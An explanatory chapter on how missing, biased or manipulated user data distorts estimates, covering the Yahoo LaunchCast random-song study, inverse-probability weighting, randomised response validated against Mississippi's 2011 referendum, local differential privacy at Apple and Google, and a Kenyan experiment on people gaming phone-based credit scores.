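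Users also decide what to reveal based on mistaken ideas about memory. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. Some thought an assistant forgot everything when a conversation ended, while others thought their chats became part of the model's training data and might reach other people. People with the first belief may share more than they would if they understood the system, and those with the second may hold back more than they need to. Participants described disguising details, choosing carefully what to disclose, or avoiding the memory feature. They wanted to approve, correct and delete what the assistant remembered, including its inferences about them.

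### What people tell only a chatbot

Chatbot users are divided on sharing health information. Pew Research Center's *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots* reports a June 2026 survey of Americans who already used chatbots for health or medical purposes. Of these, 29 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42 percent somewhat comfortable, and 26 percent not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. The uncomfortable share is probably larger among Americans in general, because people who dislike the idea have less reason to use chatbots for health.

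Some people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell anyone else. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2026 survey by Imagining the Digital Future, asked such people what they had shared. One had asked how to hide a plumbing mistake from a landlord. Others mentioned debts, miscarriages, affairs, their sexuality, medicines they couldn't discuss with relatives, and in a few cases suicidal thoughts. Many said that AI didn't judge them.

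People can be open with a chatbot whether they value privacy for its own sake or want to avoid the consequences of disclosure. Someone who fears a friend's disapproval or a landlord's bill has a practical reason to hide a fact from that person, but not from a chatbot that they trust to keep it private. They might hold back if they thought the chatbot would inform someone. An assistant may therefore know things about a user that their family doesn't, but lack facts that the user freely tells a doctor.

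These replies are good evidence that some people tell chatbots things they keep from everyone else. They can't show how common this is, because the published replies are a selection from people who had already said yes to the question. They also can't show whether what people told the chatbot was true or complete. Surveys about secrets also miss some of the people who keep them. When asked what they told AI, one respondent answered "None of your business," and another pointed out that they would hardly tell a survey something they didn't tell other people.

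## Song ratings nobody volunteered: correcting for missing answers

Lin could measure how people who refused to share data differed from the rest because everyone had answered the questions first. Companies seldom have such a record, but they can pick some questions at random, ask people who would not otherwise have answered them, and compare the replies with those of volunteers. Yahoo's music service did this in 2006, and researchers still use the results to test methods of correcting for missing answers.

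### The random-song study

Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, let listeners rate songs from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose what to play. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of its American listeners, first published in 2007. Over three weeks, 35,786 people joined through a link in the player. Each received ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The main analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use, so it compares ratings people had chosen to give with those the same people gave on request.

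In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) reanalysed the ratings of 2,361 of these listeners and found that the two sets looked very different. Among the volunteered ratings, one star was the most common score and five stars came second. Among the ratings of random songs, one star was again the most common, but each higher score was rarer than the one below it, and there were very few fives. In about 1,700 cases, the participant had rated the random song before, and the old and new scores agreed well, so participants weren't simply harsher during the study.

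Marlin and colleagues also asked listeners how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. About 65 percent said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The table compares their answers about how often they rated songs with the estimated chance that Yahoo's database held a listener's rating for a song, given the listener's opinion of it. It treats "hate" as one star and "love" as five.

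| Opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the rating is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that rating was listeners' only control over what LaunchCast played, so it made sense to rate songs they wanted to hear more or less often and skip the ones they felt neutral about. Most people said they rated songs they hated, but the database held few of their one-star opinions, probably because LaunchCast was already playing music to their taste and they seldom heard a song they hated. A rating can therefore be missing because of what the listener chose to rate, what the system played, or both.

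These gaps caused large errors in a program that predicted ratings. Marlin and colleagues trained it on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. A version that ignored the reasons for missing ratings was off by an average of 1.21 stars, compared with 0.71 for a version that used the chances in the table. The researchers had estimated those chances from 400 other participants, who each rated ten random songs.

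A company that tested its predictions only on volunteered ratings would not have noticed the problem. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) reports that the version that ignored missing ratings predicted volunteered ratings best, while the versions that allowed for them did better on songs chosen at random. Random songs are the fairer test, because a recommender has to judge songs the listener has not yet rated.

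### Counting rare answers more heavily

Suppose 100 people hear a song. Fifty would rate it 5 and each have a 0.8 probability of submitting a rating, while the other fifty would rate it 1 and each have a 0.2 probability. On average, the service receives 40 fives and 10 ones, with a mean of 4.2, although the true mean is 3. If the service knew the probabilities, it could correct the mean by weighting each rating by one divided by the probability that it was submitted.

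| Rating | People | Chance of answering | Answers received | Weight of each answer | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The weighted mean is (50 × 5 + 50 × 1) / 100 = 3. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting* and have long used it in surveys. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied it to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). They prove that the estimate is right on average if every answer has some chance of appearing and the weighted sum is divided by the known number of people. If people who hated the song never answered, weighting could not correct for their absence.

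Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people. In the example, chance could easily produce 7 or 13 ones instead of 10. The corrected mean, calculated by dividing by the total weight, would then be 3.35 or 2.74. The uncorrected mean would vary less, between 4.40 and 4.02, but it would be wrong every time. One extra reply changes the corrected mean more when that answer is rarer.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a set of film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they knew every true score. They then hid about 95 percent of the ratings, mostly low ones, and compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to some films worth one star, and the second did so to some films worth four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the errors calculated from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions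 look much better. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors. However, the researchers knew the chance of seeing each rating in this test because they had set it themselves.

### Where the probabilities come from

A real service sees only the 40 fives and 10 ones, and several different audiences could have produced them:

- 80 people would rate the song 5 and 20 would rate it 1, and half of each group answers. The true mean is 4.2.
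- 50 people would give each rating, and they answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The true mean is 3.
- 40 people would rate it 5 and all of them answer, while 60 would rate it 1 and one in six answers. The true mean is 2.6.

Choosing between these requires knowing how the chance of answering depends on the rating, including ratings the service never received. A wrong guess gives the wrong correction. If the service used 0.4 instead of 0.2 as the probability that people who hated the song answered, the weighted mean would be 3.67. If it swapped the probabilities for people who hated the song and people who loved it, the mean would be 4.8, which is worse than no correction.

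The service can avoid guessing by calculating *worst-case bounds*. If the 50 people who didn't answer would all have rated the song 1, the mean is 2.6, and if they would all have rated it 5, the mean is 4.6. These bounds assume only that the answers received are true and that nobody's opinion falls outside the scale. But they are too wide to be useful when most answers are missing. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) reports that 97.6 percent of the possible ratings in the Yahoo data are missing, so the bounds on the average rating would be 3.9 stars apart on a scale that spans only 4.

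A random sample solves the problem most directly. If the service asks a few random listeners and half of them rate the song 5, Bayes' rule gives the missing probability:

chance of answering if the rating is 5 = (share of fives among volunteers × share of people who volunteer) / share of fives in the random sample = (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

The random sample can be small. Schnabel and colleagues used 5 percent of Yahoo's random ratings, about 2,700, to weight more than 300,000 volunteered ones. This cut the average error on the remaining random ratings from 1.15 to 0.81 stars.

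Without a random sample, a service can look for an outside variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Suppose it shows a reminder to 100 randomly chosen listeners and now receives 45 fives and 30 ones. The reminder brought in 5 more fives and 20 more ones, so most of the people it persuaded disliked the song. Only 25 people are still silent, and the worst-case bounds on the mean narrow to 2.8 and 3.8. If the service also assumes that those 25 resemble the people the reminder persuaded, it gets a mean of 3. But they may be silent because they are different. The method also fails if the reminder annoys people into giving lower ratings.

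A service that has neither must rely on an assumption, commonly that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to answer, whatever their opinion. Schnabel and colleagues tried this with 290 people shopping for a coat in a simulated online store, using facts such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. Weighting reduced the average error only from 0.92 to 0.86 stars. The assumption would be even weaker for refusals to state an income, which recorded characteristics barely explained in Goldfarb and Tucker's data. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey, describes estimating the probability of an answer as an open problem when users choose what to rate.

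### Guessing the pattern of silence

A *selection model* estimates both what people think and how their opinions affect whether they answer. Marlin and colleagues' version assumes that the chance of a listener rating a song depends only on how many stars they would give it, regardless of the listener or song. The program tries different combinations of opinions and chances until it finds one that makes the observed ratings likely.

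Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, showed that this can recover the hidden pattern accurately from artificial data. It worked less well on real listeners' ratings. When Marlin and colleagues let the program estimate the chances of rating along with everything else, it still beat the version that ignored missing ratings, but it came nowhere near the error of 0.71 stars. It tended to estimate that nearly all the missing ratings were twos, which fitted the volunteered ratings well and could not be shown to be wrong from those ratings alone.

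Later selection models have had mixed results on the same data. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014) reported better predictions than several earlier methods, but when Schnabel and colleagues tested its model on Yahoo's random songs, the average error was 1.18 stars, slightly worse than the 1.15 of an ordinary method. *not-MIWAE* (2020) did better. Its model filled in missing ratings with a distribution closer to that of the random songs than the same kind of model did when it ignored why ratings were missing. Researchers could judge both models only because Yahoo had collected ratings of randomly chosen songs, and a developer without such ratings would not know which model to trust.

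### Users who look the same however long the assistant watches

Even a complete record of a user's choices may not reveal whether the user is biased. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that watches a user choose repeatedly between options, such as restaurants, but never learns how the meals turned out. The user chooses based on beliefs about how often each restaurant is good, and updates those beliefs after each meal.

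A biased user misjudges some of the meals. Let *u* be the chance that a good meal seems good to them, and *v* the chance that a bad meal does. A restaurant that is good with probability μ (mu) then seems good with probability

*u*μ + *v*(1 − μ).

Suppose two restaurants are good 80 and 40 percent of the time, and a user fails to appreciate half of the good meals but never mistakes a bad meal for a good one (*u* = 0.5, *v* = 0). To this user, the restaurants seem good 40 and 20 percent of the time. They would seem the same to an unbiased user in a town where the restaurants really are good 40 and 20 percent of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, each sequence of choices is equally likely from either one. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell the two users apart, no matter how many choices it sees. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, classification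 programs were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

An observer that also saw the real outcomes could tell simulated users apart, but an assistant would have to collect more data to do this. Biechy and colleagues propose intervening instead, by making one option fail several times in a row. This works for a different bias, *confirmation bias*, in which users discount failures of an option they already believe in. An unbiased user gives up on the failing option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to distinguish most users if the assistant also dictated their choices, and 27 if it interfered only after users had picked the option themselves.

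Forced failures do not help with the restaurant example. Its biased user always recognises a bad meal, so an extra bad meal affects both users the same way. The paper leaves open whether other interventions could expose a fixed bias with *v* above zero, and whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. It also doesn't test any of this on people. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that nobody should be allowed to fabricate outcomes. The random-song study also intervened, but only by asking people for honest opinions.

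### Chatbot answers that get no reaction

Developers who train language models on users' reactions face missing ratings, because users don't react to most answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on data from Meta's AI chatbot, where users could press and hold an answer to give it a "Love" reaction. Each of the million training examples was labelled 1 if the user had given a "Love" and 0 if not. An answer therefore got a 0 whether the user disliked it or was satisfied but didn't bother to react.

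The resulting model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely love being refused. Removing such examples with a simple safety filter helped only slightly. Correcting for missing answers would not completely solve this problem, because some users do dislike being refused, and an accurate record of their preferences would still count against a refusal that protects somebody else.

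Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to work out what silence means from the kind of answer. They use copying as their example. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that sort of text. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. Let *p* be the chance that the user likes an answer and *t* the chance that they would copy one they liked. If they do not copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is

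*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

Suppose users like 70 percent of both factual answers and chat replies (*p* = 0.7) and never copy one they dislike. If they copy 90 percent of the factual answers they like (*t* = 0.9) but only 10 percent of the chat replies they like (*t* = 0.1), then they liked 19 percent of the uncopied factual answers and 68 percent of the uncopied chat replies. A model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked would wrongly learn that users dislike most chat replies. Wang and colleagues' method estimates *p* and *t* for each answer and trains the reward model on the resulting probability that the user liked it, instead of on a yes or no.

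They prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right, but getting them right is difficult, as it was for Schnabel and colleagues. The copying rate shows only the product *p* × *t*. If users copy 7 percent of a certain kind of reply, they may like 70 percent and copy a tenth of those, or like 10 percent and copy 70 percent of those. The method has to distinguish these possibilities using patterns across many different answers. It learned accurate reward models in the experiments, but the researchers created the missing answers by hiding labels in existing datasets, so the results don't show whether it works as well on what real users leave unsaid.

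Developers could do what Yahoo did and ask users to rate a few answers chosen at random. Instead, they often pay annotators, who leave fewer gaps because they judge whatever they are assigned. But annotators are not the users, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to users. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the annotator's choice, but often lack detailed logs of how tasks were assigned. Without those logs, it is hard for outside researchers to estimate how likely each judgement was to enter the data.

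### What random questions cannot repair

Random questions about songs are fairly unintrusive. Each participant rated only ten songs, and a few thousand of these ratings improved predictions based on hundreds of thousands of other ratings. Yahoo did not have to track anyone more closely or reveal anyone's tastes to others.

But choosing the questions at random does not make people answer them. The Yahoo participants had volunteered for the study, so it cannot show how listeners who ignored the link would have rated the songs. Missing answers matter more when the question is sensitive. In the example of 1,000 users, a rate of 20 percent looked like 7.7 percent because some users didn't answer. Asking 100 of those users at random would give about the same wrong result, because the same kinds of people would refuse. Some of them might reply if chance disguised their individual answers, but otherwise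 the assistant again has to make an assumption about why they didn't answer.

Even a perfect correction describes only the group. In the example with 100 listeners, correct weighting shows that 40 of the 50 silent people dislike the song, but not which 40. A prediction program can guess what each silent listener thinks, but storing that guess means recording something the person never said, and in Marlin and colleagues' study the best guesses were still wrong by 0.71 stars on average.

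## Survey methods that protect the respondent, tested against a real vote

People with something to hide may refuse to answer or lie even when they are chosen at random, so survey researchers have looked for ways to ask a sensitive question without any single answer giving the respondent away. In *randomised response*, each respondent privately uses a coin, die or spinner to decide whether to answer truthfully. The researcher can't tell what any one answer means, but knows the odds and can use them to remove the effect of chance from the total.

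### Disguising an answer with a die

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed giving each respondent a spinner that pointed to group A or group B. The respondent would spin it out of sight and say only whether it pointed to their own group. A version with a die is easier to follow. The respondent says "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, whatever the truth, and answers truthfully on any other number. If π is the true share of people with the trait, then

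share who say "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × π.

If 30 percent say "yes", π is (0.30 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20 percent. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 people, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Rolled a one, said "yes" | Rolled a six, said "no" | Told the truth | Total "yes" | Total "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait (200) | 33 | 33 | 133 | 167 | 33 |
| Do not have it (800) | 133 | 133 | 533 | 133 | 667 |
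| All (1,000) | 167 | 167 | 667 | 300 | 700 |

Of the 300 people who say "yes", 167 have the trait, so a "yes" raises the probability that someone has it from 20 to 56 percent. A "no" lowers it to 5 percent. Respondents can therefore attribute a "yes" to the die, but their answers still partly reveal whether they have the trait.

The die also makes the estimate less precise. With *n* respondents, the variance of the estimate is 0.2 × 0.8 / *n* = 0.16/*n* for truthful direct answers, and 0.3 × 0.7 / (*n* × (4/6)²) = 0.47/*n* with the die. The survey therefore needs about three times as many people for the same precision. For a trait that only 2 percent of people have, it needs about 17 times as many. Warner argued that this can be worthwhile because a larger sample reduces random error but not error from lying. Warner expected people to cooperate more if their answers revealed less, but left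 that question to future experiments.

### The Mississippi referendum

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll taken the day before found that 44 percent of likely voters planned to vote "no", but 57.6 percent did. Many people had probably been unwilling to admit that they opposed the amendment, since other results on the ballot didn't differ from the poll in this way.

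Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used this result to test four ways of asking. They telephoned people in 19 counties whom public records listed as having voted, and 2,655 took part. They knew each county's result but not how any individual had voted. Overall, 65.3 percent had voted "no". They chose counties where the "no" vote was higher than support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict, because they expected more people there to hide their vote. Asking directly might therefore work better elsewhere.

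Most respondents answered one or two indirect questions before the direct one. In the *list experiment*, one group heard four activities, such as discussing politics with family or paying union dues, and said how many they had done but not which. Another group heard the same list plus voting "yes" on the amendment. The average counts were 1.54 and 2.11, a difference of 0.56 before rounding, which suggests that 56 percent had voted "yes" and 44 percent "no".

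In the *endorsement experiment*, one group rated the state's governor, and a second group rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating in the second group suggests opposition to the amendment, though researchers need a statistical model to estimate votes from the ratings.

For randomised response, people tossed a coin and said "no" only if it came up tails and they had voted "no". Otherwise they said "yes". About half of the "no" voters should have tossed tails, so the researchers could estimate the "no" vote by doubling the share of "no" answers. Of those who answered, 31.6 percent said "no", which gives an estimate of 63 percent.

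The table compares weighted estimates of the "no" vote with the county results. The weighting makes the sample more like the electorate. The typical error counts large mistakes more heavily.

| Method | People asked | Gave no answer | Average error (percentage points) | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | −23.6 | 24.2 |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | −14.9 | 16.8 |
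| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | under 1% | +6.9 | 11.8 |
| Randomised response | 943 | 13% | +4.0 | 7.5 |

When Rosenfeld and colleagues compared the methods using equal samples of 940 people, the direct question gave the most precise estimate, but that estimate was far from the truth. Randomised response was the next most precise. The endorsement experiment's standard errors were about twice as large as those of randomised response, partly because it covered only one politician. The list experiment failed a statistical check of its assumptions, one of which is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people answer about the other items.

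Randomised response performed best overall, but it is less clear why. Under the Mississippi rules, only someone who hadn't voted "yes" could answer "no", so the coin didn't protect people who gave the answer they might want to hide. The die does protect them, because anyone might have rolled a six.

Some respondents also misunderstood the procedure. On a practice question about whether they had voted, to which "yes" was always correct, about 8 percent of respondents said "no". If people made this mistake equally often on the real question, the estimated "no" vote would be about 11 points too high. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that counties with more mistaken practice answers didn't have higher estimates. In another check, 65 percent of those who reported their first coin toss said it was heads, when about half should have. Under one set of assumptions, allowing for people who hadn't really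 tossed a coin lowered the estimate to 54.9 percent, still closer to the truth than the direct question's 40 percent.

The coin also couldn't correct for people who never took part. The survey's response rate was only 5.3 percent, and weighting for missing answers made little difference, perhaps because the voter records had few personal details.

### When people ignore the die

Randomised response asks some innocent people to say "yes" to something they haven't done, and some refuse. Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan (1982) fixed the supposedly random outcomes in advance, so they knew what each respondent was supposed to say. A quarter said "no" when they should have said "yes". Van der Heijden and colleagues (2000) used randomised response with people who had all committed fraud, and it put the share at only about 50 percent.

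Refusals can ruin an estimate. In the example of 1,000 people, suppose the 133 people without the trait who roll a one all say "no". Only 167 people then say "yes", and the formula gives a rate of zero.

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better* (2018), tested the method on 6,152 online workers, who could earn $2 by cheating in a dice game. In one version of the game, they privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they were right. Far more than one in six claimed to be right, implying that about 25 percent of participants had cheated. Only about 10 percent of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and a form of randomised response similar to the die did no better. In another version of the game, where the computer could see who had cheated, that form of randomised response gave a slightly negative cheating rate because some people said "no" when they should have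 said "yes".

Höglinger and Jann also tested the *crosswise model*, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. With this method, nearly 30 percent of the cheaters in the prediction game admitted cheating, but it also counted about 11 percent of the honest players as cheaters. These false positives brought its estimate closer to the true total. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, raise the same concern about false positives in both the crosswise model and list experiments.

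The Mississippi study could check only totals, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Its respondents had a real coin and a practice question, while the online workers chose a numbered box on a screen and read the instruction inside it. An assistant would probably use something closer to the on-screen method, and users might reasonably suspect that the software recorded which box they chose.

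Researchers can estimate how many people always say "no" by giving two random groups different rules, as Clark and Desharnais proposed in 1998. Suppose the second group must say "yes" on a two as well as a one. Among people who follow the rules, this changes only the answers of those without the trait, since those with it would already say "yes" on a two. If 21.7 percent say "yes" in the first group and 35 percent in the second, the difference of 13.3 points is one-sixth of the rule-followers without the trait, so they make up 80 percent of the sample. The remaining "yes" answers imply that another 10 percent follow the rules and have the trait. The last 10 percent always say "no" and may or may not have it. The true rate is therefore between 10 and 20 percent, whereas the ordinary formula would give 7.5 percent for the first group. This correction doesn't require identifying anyone, but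 it needs a large sample.

### Adding noise on the user's device

Software can carry out the randomising itself. Under *local differential privacy*, a phone or computer adds random errors to a fact before sending it, so the company never receives the true value. For any two possible true values, the method guarantees that

P(report if the first value is true) ≤ e^ε × P(report if the second value is true).

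A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With the die, the probability of a "yes" is 5/6 for people with the trait and 1/6 for people without it. The ratio is 5, so ε is ln 5, or about 1.6. The 2019 tutorial *Local Differential Privacy* traces the technique to Warner's method.

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers iOS 11, lists an ε of 2 for reports on which types of health data people edited and 4 for emoji, with at most one report a day for each. For a yes-or-no answer, the phone would send the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), or 12 percent when ε is 2 and 1.8 percent when it is 4. If 20 percent of users had a trait, a single "yes" would raise the probability that the sender had it to 65 percent when ε is 2 and 93 percent when it is 4.

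Repeated reports reveal more. If someone with the trait rolls the die each day for six days, they will on average say "yes" five times and "no" once, raising the probability that they have it from 20 to over 99 percent. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports that ε was 1 or 2 for each item but could total 16 a day, and the allowance renewed daily. According to 9to5Mac, Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, said that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee". With an ε of 14, one day's reports could raise the probability that someone has a one-in-a-million illness to about 55 percent. Apple says it attaches no identifier to the reports, which should make them harder to combine.

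Google's *RAPPOR* (2014) limits this problem by having the device randomise a fact once and store the result. The device then adds fresh noise to the stored result for each report, so averaging many reports recovers only the randomised value.

Users may struggle to find out how well they are protected. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their settings. In 2026, Harvard researchers launched a public registry of real-world uses of differential privacy, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*.

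Apple also uses the technique with generative AI, but for short image requests, not conversations. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular phrase has been used in a request for a Genmoji, a custom emoji made by AI. Devices sometimes send a random answer, and hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can detect it. Apple planned to extend this to its Writing Tools, which help users edit text. The post doesn't give a value for ε. Only users who opt in to sharing device analytics take part, so the results may still suffer from selection bias.

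Phones follow the randomising rules more reliably than people do, but a phone can only disguise what it has recorded. If a heavy drinker has told an assistant that they hardly drink, the phone will add noise to a false answer, and the estimate of heavy drinking will still be too low.

### Finding out how many, but not who

A developer could use randomised response to check a safety monitor even if users lie when asked directly. The test described earlier flags 240 of 1,000 users, 160 of them correctly, and misses 40 who have the trait. If everyone uses a die to answer the sensitive question and follows the rules, about 147 of the flagged users and 153 of the others will say "yes". Applying the formula to each group gives 160 flagged users and 40 others with the trait. The developer can then calculate the test's true sensitivity, 80 percent, and its true false-positive rate, 10 percent. False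 direct answers made the false-positive rate look like 21 percent. With only 1,000 users, chance could easily turn the estimate of 40 into 10 or 70, so the developer would need many more users.

The developer still wouldn't know which users the test had missed. An assistant could offer extra protection to everyone who said "yes", which would reach 167 of the 200 people with the trait and 133 without it. But if users expected a "yes" to bring restrictions or a call to a relative, those with something to hide would again have a reason to say "no", whatever they rolled. Making each answer more reliable would strengthen that reason, because a "yes" would reveal more about the user. A developer can use the total to decide on precautions for all users, such as adding an alcohol warning to every answer about a certain medicine. An assistant needs other evidence to decide which users need protection.

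## Phone users in Kenya who were paid to mislead an algorithm

When users' answers are unreliable, a developer can look at their behaviour instead. Lenders in Kenya already do this with apps that record how a borrower uses a phone and a program that turns the record into a credit score. By one estimate from 2018, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. But people can change their behaviour too. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender's algorithm approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

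*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites both figures as background to an experiment that paid people to fool an algorithm. The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to put an app on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts and the battery level. The researchers measured how easily people could change some of these features, used the results to build a scoring rule that accounts for faking, and compared it with a standard rule.

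### What it costs to fake a signal

In some weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, so they could attribute the average change in behaviour to the payment.

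They assume that faking gets harder the further people move from their natural behaviour. Someone who would naturally send *x*₀ texts, and who earns β for each text, chooses the number *x* that maximises

β*x* − (*c*/2) × (*x* − *x*₀)²,

where *c* measures how costly texts are to fake. The best choice is *x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*. If a payment of one cent per text leads people to send about 29 extra texts a week, then *c* is 1/29, or about 0.035. The table shows some of the estimates.

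| Behaviour | Estimated cost (*c*) | Extra per week if each one earns a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, paying a cent per text brought 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But the order makes sense, since texts cost less than calls and sending 20 texts is easier than finding 20 people who will each send one. Responses were also roughly proportional to the payment, as the formula implies, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

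### Choosing weights that still work afterwards

A scoring rule adds up a person's signals, each multiplied by a weight. The standard method chooses the weights that best predict a trait from natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Record people's natural behaviour and the true value of the trait, to learn what each signal predicts.
2. Pay people to change single behaviours, to learn what each signal costs to fake and how much this varies between people.
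3. For any set of weights, calculate how each person would respond.
4. Choose the weights that give the smallest average error *after* that response.

With one signal, the fourth step means minimising the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + β/*c*))²,

where *y* is the true value and α is a constant. The standard method leaves out β/*c*.

Faking makes the rule less accurate because some people are better at it than others. If everyone could fake equally well, all the scores would rise by the same amount, and the constant could cancel the rise.

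An invented example with two signals, texts and calls, shows how the weights change. Income has a variance of 1. Each signal equals a person's income plus random noise, and the noise has a variance of 0.5 for texts and 1 for calls, so texts predict income better. Nobody can fake calls, and half of all people can't fake texts either. The other half, whatever their income, raise their texts by four times the weight that the rule gives to texts.

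| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Squared error if nobody fakes | Squared error after faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Calls only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard, retrained until it settles | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted for faking | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Under the standard rule, people who can fake raise their texts by 2, which raises their estimated income by 1. The constant then subtracts the average rise, 0.5, from everyone's estimate. This leaves the fakers' estimates 0.5 too high and everyone else's 0.5 too low, which doubles the squared error. Ignoring texts avoids the faking but loses so much information that the error is just as large. The adjusted rule gives texts less weight and calls more.

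Retraining on the latest data, which Björkegren and colleagues describe as common in industry, works almost as well here, but it can fail. In one simulation with three signals, they chose numbers to show how badly standard methods can do. The standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people responded. With retraining, the weight on the easiest signal to fake then swung between high and low, and the error stayed above 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the adjusted rule. They also show that lasso, which drops weak signals, can drop the wrong one, because it starts with the less predictive signal even if that signal is harder to fake.

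### Giving data less weight than the best forecast would

The retrained rule in the example makes the best possible use of the data it produces, yet a rule with less weight on texts does slightly better. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why. In their model, a designer tries to match a decision to people's natural behaviour but sees only one signal, which some people fake more than others. If natural behaviour and the ability to fake both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error with weight β is

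(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part of the error comes from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second comes from faking. A naive designer sets the weight β to 1 and gets an error of 1, no better than ignoring the data. Retraining settles at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the forecast from the same data, but it gives people less reason to fake, so the data improve.

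A designer who sets β at the lower weight of 0.59 will be tempted to raise it, because people then fake so little that the best forecast from the resulting data would use a weight of 0.74. But raising it would encourage more faking. The shop that couldn't promise to ignore a customer's first purchase had the same problem. Competition makes the problem worse, because a bank that underuses credit data loses business to one that doesn't. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that the settled weight of 0.68 may describe a competitive market, and that a government could improve on it.

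Their result depends on what the designer wants to know. If a college cares enough about the skill of preparing for a test, and not just the knowledge the test is meant to measure, it may do better to give scores more weight.

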